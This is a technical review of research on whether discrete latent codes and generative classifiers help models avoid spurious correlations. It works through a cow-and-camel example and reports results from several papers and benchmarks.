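The vector-quantised autoencoder of van den Oord and colleagues encodes an image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes. With 512 codebook entries, each code carries up to 9 bits, so the grid can hold up to 9,216 bits. Recording whether the ground is grass or sand takes only one bit, so a finite codebook of this kind does almost nothing to keep that information out of the encoding.

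A model that uses a single code per picture has much less capacity, because it needs a separate prototype for every combination of features. Ten features with two values each would take 1,024 prototypes, whereas a model with a separate variable for each feature needs only ten binary variables.

Even a code with very few bits won't necessarily drop spurious features first, because reconstruction error gives more weight to features that change more pixels. The code might lose a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, but it would probably keep grass that fills half a photograph, and it could lose a small cow in a large field before it loses the field.

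When prototypes are scarce, averaging can also cause classification errors. Suppose a classifier gives each picture the label of the nearest of the two prototypes that split the cow table by animal. Their animal and background values are 1 and 0.8 for cows and −1 and −0.8 for camels. A clear cow on grass is at a squared distance of 0.04 from the cow prototype and 7.24 from the camel prototype. For a clear cow on sand, the distances are 3.24 and 4.04, so the label is still correct, but the margin is nine times smaller. If fog lowers the animal value from 1 to 0.7, the classifier still labels the cow on grass correctly, but it labels the cow on sand a camel because the squared distance is 2.93 to the camel prototype and 3.33 to the cow prototype.

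### Categorical and Gaussian latent variables

The cleanest way to test discreteness is to replace the Gaussian latent variables of a variational autoencoder with discrete ones and keep the same networks. Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, using variables that each take one of a fixed number of categories. They spaced the categories evenly between 0 and 1, so that neighbouring categories could represent similar pictures, and gave every category the same prior probability.

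They trained 300 copies of each model on each of six standard datasets, then applied six measures of how well the latent variables separated the known features. The categorical model did better in 31 of the 36 comparisons. Their preferred measure was the mutual information gap, which is large when one latent variable carries much more information about a feature than any other variable. On this measure, the categorical model's median score was 50% to 336% higher on five datasets but no higher on the sixth. Its median scores were still only 8.5 to 28.8 out of 100, so the separation was far from complete.

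Friede and colleagues attribute the advantage of categorical variables to the effect of rotation. Rotating two Gaussian latent variables of equal variance leaves the penalty for departing from the prior unchanged, so training does little to align each variable with a single feature. Categorical variables form a grid, where a point's nearest neighbours lie along the axes and its diagonal neighbours are at least √2 times farther away. In a test on circles that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, the best, fifth-best and tenth-best of 50 Gaussian models all had visibly rotated latent spaces, while those of the categorical models were generally aligned with the axes.

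The study assumes that the features vary independently, so it does not test whether models absorb correlations. Its explanation suggests that discrete models would have an advantage on confounded data, because the Gaussian models of Träuble and colleagues responded to correlated features with much the same kind of rotation. But a discrete model can also mix features without rotation.

### The prior over codes

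Suppose an encoder describes each picture in the cow table with two discrete variables. A separate code records the animal and the ground, while a mixed code records the animal and whether the ground is usual for it. Both codes identify all four combinations of animal and ground. The table gives the average number of nats per picture that each code uses under different priors, calculated from the cow table.

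| Prior | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, two values per variable | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Uniform, ten values per variable, random encoder | 1.386 | 1.018 |
| Independent variables, learned frequencies | 1.386 | 1.018 |
| Frequencies learned for whole codes | 1.018 | 1.018 |

With ten values per variable, the mixed code can use nine for "usual ground" and one for "unusual ground". An encoder that picks at random among the nine matches the uniform prior exactly and saves 0.368 nats. The same saving makes a Gaussian model with an independent prior favour mixing.

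A vector-quantised autoencoder avoids this pressure because its first stage penalises every code equally (top row) and its second stage learns the frequencies of whole codes (bottom row). Neither stage rewards mixing the animal with the ground or separating them. The advantage comes from the prior, so a Gaussian autoencoder with a learned joint prior over its latent variables should share it.

It is less clear which row describes the categorical model of Friede and colleagues. Its encoder is random, which makes the saving possible, but they found that late in training it tended to settle on a single category for each variable. Reconstruction error also penalizes the mixed code in their model. If the encoder picks the wrong value for the first variable, the mixed code turns a cow on grass into a camel on sand, a squared error of 8, while the separate code changes only the animal, an error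 of 4. We can't tell which effect is larger without an experiment on correlated features.

### Three families on the same pictures

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) come closest to comparing the three families in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. They trained Gaussian variational autoencoders, a vector-quantised autoencoder and a GAN on four datasets of rendered scenes and robot pictures. An ordinary GAN has no encoder to recover the latent values from a generated picture, so they added one.

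Their own method, latent quantisation, gives each latent variable its own list of ten numbers and rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one. They used twice as many variables as there were features. Isaac3D, a set of rendered robot scenes, has nine features, so the model had 18 variables and 180 numbers, which can form 10¹⁸ codes. Reusing a few numbers in many combinations should encourage the decoder to give each number a constant meaning. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, favours simple mappings from codes to pictures.

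The table gives the average modularity over the four datasets. A modularity of 1 means that each latent variable carries information about only one feature.

| Model | Latent values | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Continuous | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | Gaussian | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | Gaussian | 0.58 |
| Vector-quantised autoencoder | Discrete vectors | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder with latent quantisation | Discrete numbers | 0.76 |
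| GAN with encoder | Continuous | 0.50 |
| GAN with encoder and latent quantisation | Discrete numbers | 0.63 |

Discreteness alone does not explain these results, since the vector-quantised autoencoder did no better than the Gaussian models. The latent-quantised autoencoder's modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.68 when all its variables shared one list of numbers, and to 0.63 without weight decay. Adding weight decay to the vector-quantised autoencoder brought it fairly close to the latent-quantised one. Hsu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why latent quantisation works so well, and they worry that it suits the benchmarks because their features are discrete.

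All the features were independent, and the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. The experiment therefore ranks the models on how well they separate independent features. It does not show how often each model generates each combination of features.

In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) let all the latent variables share one list of numbers and added a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the variables are from being independent. On three of the same kinds of dataset, the penalty raised the DCI score from 0.73 to 0.86 for simple 3D scenes, from 0.56 to 0.59 for Isaac3D and from 0.34 to 0.46 for pictures of a real robot arm.

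Baykal and colleagues conclude that discrete models beat continuous ones on this measure for all three datasets, but the robot-arm results are closer than that suggests. Without the penalty, their quantised model scored 0.34, while the Gaussian β-VAE and the latent-quantised autoencoder both scored 0.36. Even with the penalty, the separation was incomplete on the simplest scenes. When they varied the latent variable for floor colour in one picture, orange never appeared, which suggests that the variable's effect still depended on the rest of the picture.

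Their penalty would probably do harm on confounded data. In the cow table, the separate code has a total correlation of 0.368 nats, because its two variables are as closely linked as the animals and the ground, while the mixed code has a total correlation of zero. The penalty, which improved the scores on independent features, would therefore push the model to mix correlated ones. Funke and colleagues identified this problem for continuous latent variables.

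### Rare events and small models

Whether discrete codes help a model keep minority groups is a separate question from whether they separate features. Some evidence on the first question comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) trained models to predict what happens next in small grid worlds, using data from one million steps of random movement. Picking up a key and passing through a door were rare in these data, much like cows on sand in the cow table.

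The models that used codes from a vector-quantised autoencoder predicted the rare events better than the models that used continuous values, but the difference disappeared once the prediction networks were large enough. When the networks had too little capacity to learn everything, those using continuous values lost accuracy faster.

Meyer and colleagues then gave the prediction network the same codes in two forms and concluded that the gain came from the one-hot form, a list of zeros with a single one marking the chosen code, rather than from discreteness. If this carries over to pictures, a small second-stage model might keep more cows on sand when it receives one-hot codes. But the grid worlds contained no confounder, and predicting the next step in a game differs from generating photographs. In the 2025 comparison of picture generators described earlier, the discrete MaskGIT did worse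 than continuous models at unseen combinations.

### Discrete tokens in a vision transformer

In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether discrete codes change what a classifier relies on. They used a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. The researchers gave the model a discrete code for each patch, produced by a vector-quantised encoder, in place of the pixels or alongside them. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

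One test used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, out of those that follow either shape or texture. It was 0.42 for the ordinary transformer, 0.62 for the one with codes and 0.96 for people. When continuous features from a network of the same design replaced the codes, shape bias was about 0.3.

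Accuracy on other pictures gives similar evidence about texture but weaker evidence about backgrounds. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted in the style of paintings, the sketch test uses black-and-white drawings, and ObjectNet controls the background and viewpoint of photographed objects. The last row gives the range over six sizes of continuous feature.

| Input to the transformer | ImageNet | Stylized | Sketches | ObjectNet |
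|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.7% | 10.4% | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| Codes | 78.7% | 22.2% | 39.1% | 30.3% |
| Pixels and codes | 79.5% | 19.4% | 34.6% | 30.6% |
| Pixels and continuous features | 78.3–78.6% | 9.2–10.5% | 24.9–25.5% | 26.9–28.4% |

Discrete codes roughly doubled the accuracy on repainted pictures but added less than two points on ObjectNet, the test closest to the example of cows on sand. For a smaller transformer, using codes without pixels lowered the ObjectNet score from 24.5% to 24.0%. These results fit the idea that codes remove fine texture and keep whatever fills many patches.

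The decoded pictures support the same explanation. Codes usually preserved an object's shape while changing its fine detail, and in one picture of a dog they also changed the background. They failed on text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects. In one photograph the codes lost the maker's logo on a car wheel, so a classifier would have to recognise the tyre itself. In another they lost the whales that the classifier was supposed to find. Although the logo was an incidental clue and the whales were the core feature, both were small.

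Having codes mattered more than how many there were. With a smaller encoder, going from 1,024 codes to 8,192 lowered accuracy on repainted pictures from 22.0% to 20.9% and raised it on ObjectNet from 26.0% to 27.5%. Mao and colleagues did not report codebooks smaller than 1,024, so their experiment does not test codes as scarce as the two prototypes in the cow table, which blend animal and ground. They also did not control or measure the correlations in ImageNet. Their results are good evidence that codes can shift decisions from texture to shape, but weak evidence about confounded backgrounds.

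### Confounders inside learned concepts

Some classifiers base their decisions on a small set of named concepts, such as "hooves" or "hump", so that people can check the reasoning. These classifiers don't generate pictures, but they can be used to test whether a narrow description keeps irrelevant information out. Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that irrelevant information often gets in anyway.

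The main problem is concept leakage, in which a concept's value also carries information unrelated to it. In one study, leakage reportedly occurred even after the researchers had removed the correlations between concepts. A second group of researchers hypothesised that leakage happens when there are too few named concepts to hold everything useful for predicting the label, because training then puts the remaining information into them anyway. If so, a short list of concepts makes leakage worse. They proposed adding unnamed concepts to hold the extra information.

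In other studies in the survey, maps of the pixels that influenced each concept included irrelevant background as well as the relevant part. When researchers covered the part that showed a concept, the models still gave values for it. A network that predicts hooves when the hooves are hidden may be relying on something that usually appears with them, possibly grass.

These models learned from labelled concepts. Models that discover concepts or prototypes without labels have even less guidance. Sinha and Zhang consider them less trustworthy because nobody controls what each concept represents, and also name sampling bias in the training data as a weakness of earlier models that score parts of the input. The evidence on leakage concerns classifiers, so it shows how a confounder can enter a decision through a concept, but not how often a prototype-based generator would reproduce that confounder.

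### Finding and removing a spurious prototype

Prototypes are attractive in practice because people can inspect them. If a classifier labels a picture "cow" partly because it resembles a prototype of grass, a person can recognise the grass and delete that prototype. A prototype that shows a cow on grass is harder to correct, because deleting it also removes the cow.

This benefit does not depend on discrete codes. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built a model whose latent space is Gaussian and whose classifier uses one prototype per class, placed at the class's average latent value. The decoder can turn each prototype into a picture. For two classes with the same spread, the classifier adds up the latent values with a visible weight for each:

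weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

The cow table shows what removal could achieve in such a model. Suppose one latent variable is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Its average is 0.8 for cows and −0.8 for camels, with a variance of 0.36 within each class. Another variable is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, plus normal noise with a variance of 0.36. Used alone, it identifies the animal correctly 95.2% of the time. The weights are then 5.56 for the animal and 4.44 for the ground. Setting the ground weight to zero removes the ground from the decision. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from the experiments of Haselhoff and colleagues.

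| Classifier | All training pictures | Cows on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and ground | 96.2% | 63.1% |
| Ground removed | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Removing the ground variable lowers average accuracy by one point and raises accuracy on the minority groups by 32 points. But this calculation assumes that the latent space has separated animal from ground. If it has rotated the two features by 45 degrees, one variable encodes animal plus ground and the other encodes animal minus ground. Deleting the second makes the classifier guess at random on cows on sand, and deleting the first does the same for cows on grass. Inspection might reveal the problem, but deleting a single variable would not solve it.

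Someone also has to recognise the spurious feature in the decoded prototype, which is easy for grass but may be hard for a faint difference between two X-ray machines. If the classifier trains again after a prototype is deleted, the spurious information could leak back into the remaining prototypes, so worst-group accuracy needs measuring after every correction.

### A comparison that would settle the question

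A decisive experiment would train all the model families on the same confounded images and change one part of the design at a time. Comparing an ordinary vector-quantised model with an ordinary Gaussian one changes several parts at once, because the vector-quantised model has discrete codes, a grid of many codes and a learned prior. The following comparisons would separate the effects of these parts.

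| Question | Models to compare | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Do discrete values matter? | Gaussian and categorical variables | Networks, learned prior, information per picture |
| Does codebook size matter? | From 2 to 512 prototypes | One code per picture |
| Does the number of codes matter? | One of 1,024 codes, or ten two-valued codes | 10 bits per picture |
| Does the prior matter? | Independent or learned jointly | The same trained encoder and decoder |
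| Does the family matter? | GAN, variational autoencoder, discrete model, diffusion model | Data, network size, amount of tuning |

The data should have a known confounder, as in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026). That paper draws a confounder uniformly between −3 and 3 and uses it to set the probabilities of three labels. When the confounder is 0, the middle label has a probability of 79%, and when it is 3, one of the other labels has a probability above 99.9%. Each example is a point in the plane, made by adding noise and a shift that depends on the confounder to the centre for its label. The experimenter can therefore work out which points should appear if the label no longer depended on the confounder, and compare them with the points a model generates. Training on such points takes little compute, but they have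 no backgrounds or textures, so later experiments would need to use images.

In their image experiments, Reddy and colleagues vary the share of coloured digits that take their assigned colour. Their measure of confounding was 0.072 when this share was 0.10, 1.244 at 0.50, 3.585 at 0.90 and 4.041 at 0.95. Raising the share ninefold, from 0.10 to 0.90, raised the measure about fiftyfold, so the two are not directly proportional, although the paper describes them that way. Evenly spaced shares would therefore give very unevenly spaced amounts of confounding.

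Experiments also have to vary the length of training. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a study of models that generate sound and video together, trained a model for 400, 1,500 or 6,000 steps on artificial data. More training made the model rely less on the shortcut when the confounding was 0.95 or weaker, but more on it when the confounding was complete. The error on new combinations also rose from 0.003 to 0.13 as the spurious feature went from two possible values to eight. An experiment with one training length and a two-valued background could therefore miss most of the effect, or lead researchers to wrongly attribute it to the type of model.

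Results also depend on how the experimenter uses a trained model. In a coloured-digit test in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, a classifier trained on the original pictures scored 99.5% when colour still matched the digit and 8.3% when it did not. On the mismatched pictures, an approach based on a conditional variational autoencoder scored 11.3% when it followed the observed correlation and 29.6% when it intervened on the colour. A fair comparison of model families would first draw ordinary samples from each, then test interventions separately.

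Absorption should be measured separately in a model's samples and in decisions based on its latent space. For the samples, the experimenter would generate 10,000 pictures per model and have people, or a classifier trained on balanced pictures, label them. An estimated minority share of 10% would then have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. For the decisions, the experimenter would train the same simple classifier on each latent space, using confounded pictures, and measure its worst-group accuracy.

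The modularity score of Hsu and colleagues would suit the latent space only on balanced pictures, which pair animals and ground at random. In the cow table, animal and ground are correlated, so a latent variable that records only the animal still carries 0.53 bits about the ground. That variable would score 0.31 on the cow table even though it separates the two perfectly, but it would score 1 on balanced pictures.

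The two opening arguments lead to opposite predictions about how shrinking the codebook affects worst-group accuracy. If a short codebook leaves out spurious detail, accuracy should rise as the experimenter removes prototypes, as long as the reconstructions still show the right animal. If prototypes blend features that occur together, accuracy should fall. Repeating the test with a small spurious mark instead of a whole background would show whether the effect depends on the size of the spurious feature. A short codebook may well help with the mark but hurt with the background.

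## Benchmark results for classifiers built from generative models

A generative model trained with labels can classify pictures or text without a separate classifier on its latent space. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks. On every benchmark, the generative classifiers were more accurate on the minority groups or in the new setting, by half a point to 46 points. The generative objective may not have caused all of this lead.

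The experiments used diffusion models for pictures and autoregressive models for text. A GAN doesn't give a probability for a picture, so it can't classify this way. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how the three main families of generative models compare.

### How a generative model classifies

An autoregressive classifier needs one change to the usual training. A marker for the label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", replaces the marker that normally opens a text, and the model learns to predict each word from the label and the words before it. To classify a new text, the model reads it once under each label and adds up the log-probabilities of the words:

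log p(x | y) = log p(x₁ | y) + log p(x₂ | x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, y)

The classifier picks the label with the highest total log-probability. Suppose a comment scores −62.0 nats as "toxic" and −63.5 as "not toxic". If the labels are equally common, the odds that the comment is toxic are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. A word that is equally probable under both labels adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the decision.

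A diffusion model can't compute the probability of a picture directly, so the classifier uses the model's skill at removing noise as a substitute. It mixes the picture x with random noise ε,

x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

where a sets how much of the picture survives. The model then predicts the noise twice, once on the assumption that the picture shows a cow and once for a camel. The classifier repeats this with many noises and noise levels, and chooses the label with the smallest average squared error. On most of the picture benchmarks, Li and colleagues used 100 noises and tried each under both labels, so one picture took 200 runs through a large network. They call the cost impractically high at present.

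Both procedures depend only on differences between labels, so a model can classify well and still generate poor samples. In training on celebrity faces, the diffusion model reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while its faces still had obvious flaws. Li and colleagues also give an extreme example. Take any generative classifier and mix its distribution for every label with the same unrelated distribution:

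new p(x | y) = λ × p(x | y) + (1 − λ) × p_other(x)

The second term is the same for every label, so it doesn't change their ranking. With λ at 0.01, a model of cows and camels could produce pictures of trees 99% of the time and still classify animals exactly as before.

### The argument for learning core features

A classifier trained only to predict the label can rely on the ground alone. If that is all it has learned from the cow table, it might give the label "cow" a probability of 90% for a cow on grass and 10% for a cow on sand. Under the logarithmic loss, each picture's training signal is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, which is 0.1 for the cow on grass and 0.9 for the cow on sand. If the network then memorises the few cows on sand one by one, their signal disappears too, and little remains from which it could learn the shape of a cow.

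Li and colleagues expect a generative classifier to avoid relying on spurious correlations because it has to model the whole image, a reason Geirhos and colleagues gave in 2020. They also expect it to give more weight to the feature that agrees with the label more consistently, which is normally the core feature. Perfectly fitted generative and discriminative classifiers would give the same answers, so these expectations depend on how imperfect models learn.

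The generative objective strongly rewards modeling animal shapes but only very weakly rewards learning which shape goes with "cow". Knowing the label can raise a picture's average log-probability by at most the information the picture carries about the label, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. In the cow table, the ground alone supplies 0.53 bits, so the shape adds 0.47, which is as tiny a part of the objective as the link between cows and grass. Yang and colleagues had already found that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning.

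### Five benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks have known minority groups. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it is gender, because the dataset has very few blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and a mention of a particular group of people can act as a shortcut. In the other two benchmarks, the test data comes from a different setting than the training data. Camelyon has tissue images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW uses satellite images from a different period for testing, and its metric is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst.

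The "hard test" in the table is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon, and worst-region accuracy for FMoW. The ordinary test uses new examples from the training distribution.

| Benchmark | Ordinary test, standard classifier | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, best baseline | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
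| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

On each hard test, the best baseline is the strongest of four discriminative methods. These are standard training, two methods that give more weight to examples a first network gets wrong, and one that balances the classes. None of the methods received labels for the spurious feature, and Li and colleagues tuned all of them on ordinary accuracy. This is realistic, since people often don't know which shortcut to expect, but it leaves out stronger methods that use such labels.

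On CelebA, the generative classifier beats class balancing by only half a point, and the table gives no margins of error, so the result is best treated as a tie. Standard training scored 50.5%, so class balancing, a much simpler change, achieved most of the same improvement.

On CivilComments, the generative classifier scored 3.3 points higher than the standard classifier in the worst group, but its overall error rate was 20.2%, compared with 9.4% for the standard classifier. A website moderator might not accept that trade. CivilComments is also the only text benchmark of the five, and according to *Generative vs. Discriminative*, a study of text classification, the evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts comes mainly from vision.

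The generative classifier's lead is by far the largest on Waterbirds, at 46.5 points, and Waterbirds is the benchmark most like the cows-on-grass example. But the generative classifier was also eight points better on the ordinary test. When Li and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy on the hard test for many trained models, the generative classifiers on Waterbirds and FMoW fell on the same line as the discriminative ones, but further along it. The plots therefore provide no evidence that a discriminative classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would have done worse on the minority groups.

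On CelebA and CivilComments, by contrast, the generative classifiers did better in the worst group than the trend among discriminative classifiers predicted at the same ordinary accuracy. This advantage is known as effective robustness. Camelyon may show it too, though its results were noisy. The generative classifiers also showed effective robustness on Living-17 and Entity-30, two datasets whose test pictures show different subtypes of each class from the training pictures, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. These comparisons are better evidence of reduced reliance on shortcuts than the larger accuracy gap on Waterbirds.

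### Gradients and the order of prediction

If discriminative training runs out of things to learn from majority examples, the gradient from those examples should shrink. Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradients from both groups during training on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority gradient soon fell almost to zero, while the minority gradient started high and fell later. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and both grew slightly.

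The discriminative half of this result fits the explanation well, but the generative half is weaker evidence. As Li and colleagues note, the gradient for a single text never vanishes, because a model can always raise that text's probability a little further. The gradient could just as well come from learning rare spellings as from learning what makes a comment toxic.

The researchers also tested whether generative training simply produces better features, which any classifier could then use. They moved the label marker from the beginning of the text to the end, so the model predicted every word without knowing the label and predicted the label last. The next table compares this model with two others of the same architecture and size.

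| What the model predicts | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label from text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Text, then label from text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text from label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding the task of predicting the text made no difference, so Li and colleagues rejected the idea of better features. The result also complicates their main argument. The second model had to model the whole input too, and it relied on shortcuts as much as the first. By the rules of probability,

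log p(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y)

so the second and third models learn the same joint distribution if they fit it perfectly. They differ in the order of prediction. A label at the end can still come from a shortcut in the text, however well the model has learned the rest. A label at the beginning influences the prediction of every later word, and the classifier has to add up the evidence from all of them. Modelling everything was evidently not enough on CivilComments, and the way the model used the label mattered more.

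The table also shows that worst-group scores depend heavily on architecture. The standard classifier in the main comparison, which processes text in both directions, scored 53.3% in the worst group, while the discriminative model with the generative model's architecture scored 35.7%. The gap between these two discriminative models, nearly 18 points, is more than twice the generative classifier's 8-point lead over the standard one.

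### Model size and the pretrained autoencoder

For image tasks, the generative classifier had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network, ResNet-50, had 26 million. To check whether size explained the generative classifier's lead, Li and colleagues trained larger ResNets, up to ResNet-152, with many settings. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon. On FMoW, the first increase in size helped but the next did not. In the main comparison on CivilComments, the generative model was smaller, with 42 million parameters to the discriminative model's 67 million.

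Extra parameters do not seem to help a standard discriminative classifier much. They did help the generative classifier on FMoW and CivilComments, in both the ordinary and the hard tests, so size probably contributed to its scores. On Camelyon, however, a small generative model did clearly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters and is a different type of network from the diffusion model. The image experiments therefore never compared the two objectives with both size and architecture held fixed, whereas the text experiment did.

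In the image experiments, the diffusion models also differed from the discriminative networks by working in the latent space of a pretrained variational autoencoder. The paper states this in its appendix, although it describes all models as trained from scratch to keep the comparison fair. The autoencoder, published with an earlier diffusion model, compresses a picture from 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each to a grid of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers each.

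Li and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with a much simpler compressor, fitted only to the benchmark's training images. It cuts each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and keeps the four directions in which the patches vary most.

| Hard test | Pretrained autoencoder | Simple compressor | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 61.7% | 32.9% |
| CelebA | 69.4% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
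| Camelyon | 90.8% | 93.8% | 78.3% |

The paper concludes that pretraining had no consistent effect, since the simple compressor did better on two of the three datasets. On Waterbirds, however, pretraining accounts for 17.7 points of the 46.5-point lead, over a third of the paper's most striking result. The remaining 28.8 points are still a large lead, and the gains on CelebA and Camelyon do not depend on the pretrained autoencoder.

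A discriminative ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs did better on CelebA than one trained from scratch, but it still lacked the effective robustness of the generative classifier.

### A Gaussian example

To find out when a generative classifier should do better, Li and colleagues turned to a problem simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

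- The core feature is y plus normal noise with standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature is y × B in 90% of examples and −y × B in the rest, where B sets its scale.
- The remaining features, about a thousand of them, are pure noise.

The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class and assumes that both classes have the same spread. It weights each feature as the prototype classifier of Haselhoff and colleagues does, but adjusts for any correlation between features. The discriminative classifier is logistic regression.

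In the main experiment σ was 0.15, small enough for the core feature alone to classify almost every example correctly. The two classifiers had about the same ordinary accuracy, but linear discriminant analysis was much more accurate on the minority group. It put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands. With σ at 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both measures.

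The effect of σ can be derived for unlimited training data. The calculation that follows is not in the paper. The class averages of the core feature differ by 2 and its variance within a class is σ², so dividing the first by the second gives a weight of 2/σ². With B = 1, the spurious feature has the same averages and variance as the ground in the earlier prototype example, and so the same weight, 4.44. At other scales its weight is 4.44/B. Multiplying each weight by the feature's typical size, 1 for the core feature and B for the spurious one, gives its pull on the decision:

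spurious pull / core pull = 4.44 / (2/σ²) = 2.22 × σ²

The scale B cancels out. The ratio is 5% when σ is 0.15 and 80% when σ is 0.6. In the minority group the two features indicate opposite labels, so the classifier is right only when the core feature, measured in the direction of the true label, exceeds this ratio. The next table compares this classifier with the best possible classifier for the training distribution, which logistic regression reaches with unlimited data.

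| With unlimited data | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spurious pull, linear discriminant analysis | 5% | 80% |
| Relative spurious pull, best classifier | 2.5% | 40% |
| Minority accuracy, linear discriminant analysis | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Minority accuracy, best classifier | Nearly 100% | 84% |

With σ at 0.6, the generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, gives the spurious feature twice as much weight as it should. The feature takes only two values, but the classifier models it as a normal distribution. It therefore counts the feature as 4.44 nats of evidence, when the correct amount is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 nats. Its ordinary accuracy is also lower, at 96.2% against 97.5%. As with naive Bayes and the two halves of the ground, a wrong model of the data increases reliance on the shortcut.

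With σ at 0.15, both classifiers classify the minority group almost perfectly given enough data, so the advantage of linear discriminant analysis in the experiment must come from limited data. When a straight boundary can separate the data, logistic regression moves towards the shortest weight vector that fits every training example with a fixed margin. Each of the 1,024 noise features had a variance of 0.36, so the squared length of the noise in one example is about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369, compared with about 1 for the core feature. Logistic regression can therefore fit an example with a tiny weight along that example's own noise, and the minority examples then provide almost no evidence against the spurious feature.

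If we ignore the small core noise and treat the noise in different examples as unrelated, we estimate that with 32 training examples and B = 1, the spurious feature gets about 0.78 times the core feature's weight. This is close to 0.8, the spurious feature's average agreement with the label, as if the classifier had learned nothing from the exceptions.

### Generalisation phases

Li and colleagues then varied both the scale of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise features, using 32 training examples, and mapped which classifier did better at each combination. They call these maps generalisation phase diagrams, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure.

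When the noise features vary a lot, the generative classifier is more accurate than logistic regression on both the ordinary and the shifted data, because logistic regression overfits to the noise. When they vary little, logistic regression is more accurate on both. Between these extremes, logistic regression does better on ordinary data and the generative classifier does better after the shift, because the spurious feature is strong enough to give logistic regression good ordinary accuracy but lowers its accuracy on the minority group. The reverse combination rarely occurs. As the core feature becomes less reliable, the generative classifier relies more on the spurious and noise features.

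The researchers conclude that there is "no free lunch" because neither kind of classifier always wins, even in this small family of problems. They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where the generative classifier wins on both measures, CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region, and Camelyon on the border. But they assigned the benchmarks to these regions based on the classifiers' results. Nobody has a way to measure the "noise variance" of a collection of photographs beforehand, so the diagrams can't yet be used to choose a classifier for a new collection.

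The cow table raises the practical question of how reliably a model can recognise the core feature. Clear photographs of whole animals resemble the case with σ at 0.15. Photographs of blurred, distant or partly hidden animals are closer to 0.6, where modelling the whole picture gives little protection against the spurious correlation.

### Shape bias in pretrained models

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) had earlier raised expectations for generative classifiers with *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They turned three public or company-owned text-to-image models into classifiers, using the prompt "a bad photo of a" followed by each label. They measured shape bias with the same kind of conflicting pictures that Mao and colleagues used.

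| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion (diffusion) | 93% |
| Parti (autoregressive) | 92% |
| People | 96% |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% |

Pretraining makes these figures hard to interpret. The three generative models were trained on large collections of captioned images, which may well have included many cows on beaches. Nobody controlled the correlations in those collections, so a high score could reflect varied data instead of a better objective. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in training data, size, image resolution and language encoder. In the two CLIP rows, the same trained model scored 23 points lower when it used more prompts, which shows how sensitive the measure is.

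Diffusion training might also favour shape for a reason unrelated to classification. Random noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline. When Jaini and colleagues added such noise to the images used to train and test an ordinary ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy over 17 sets of altered images fell from 56% to 43%.

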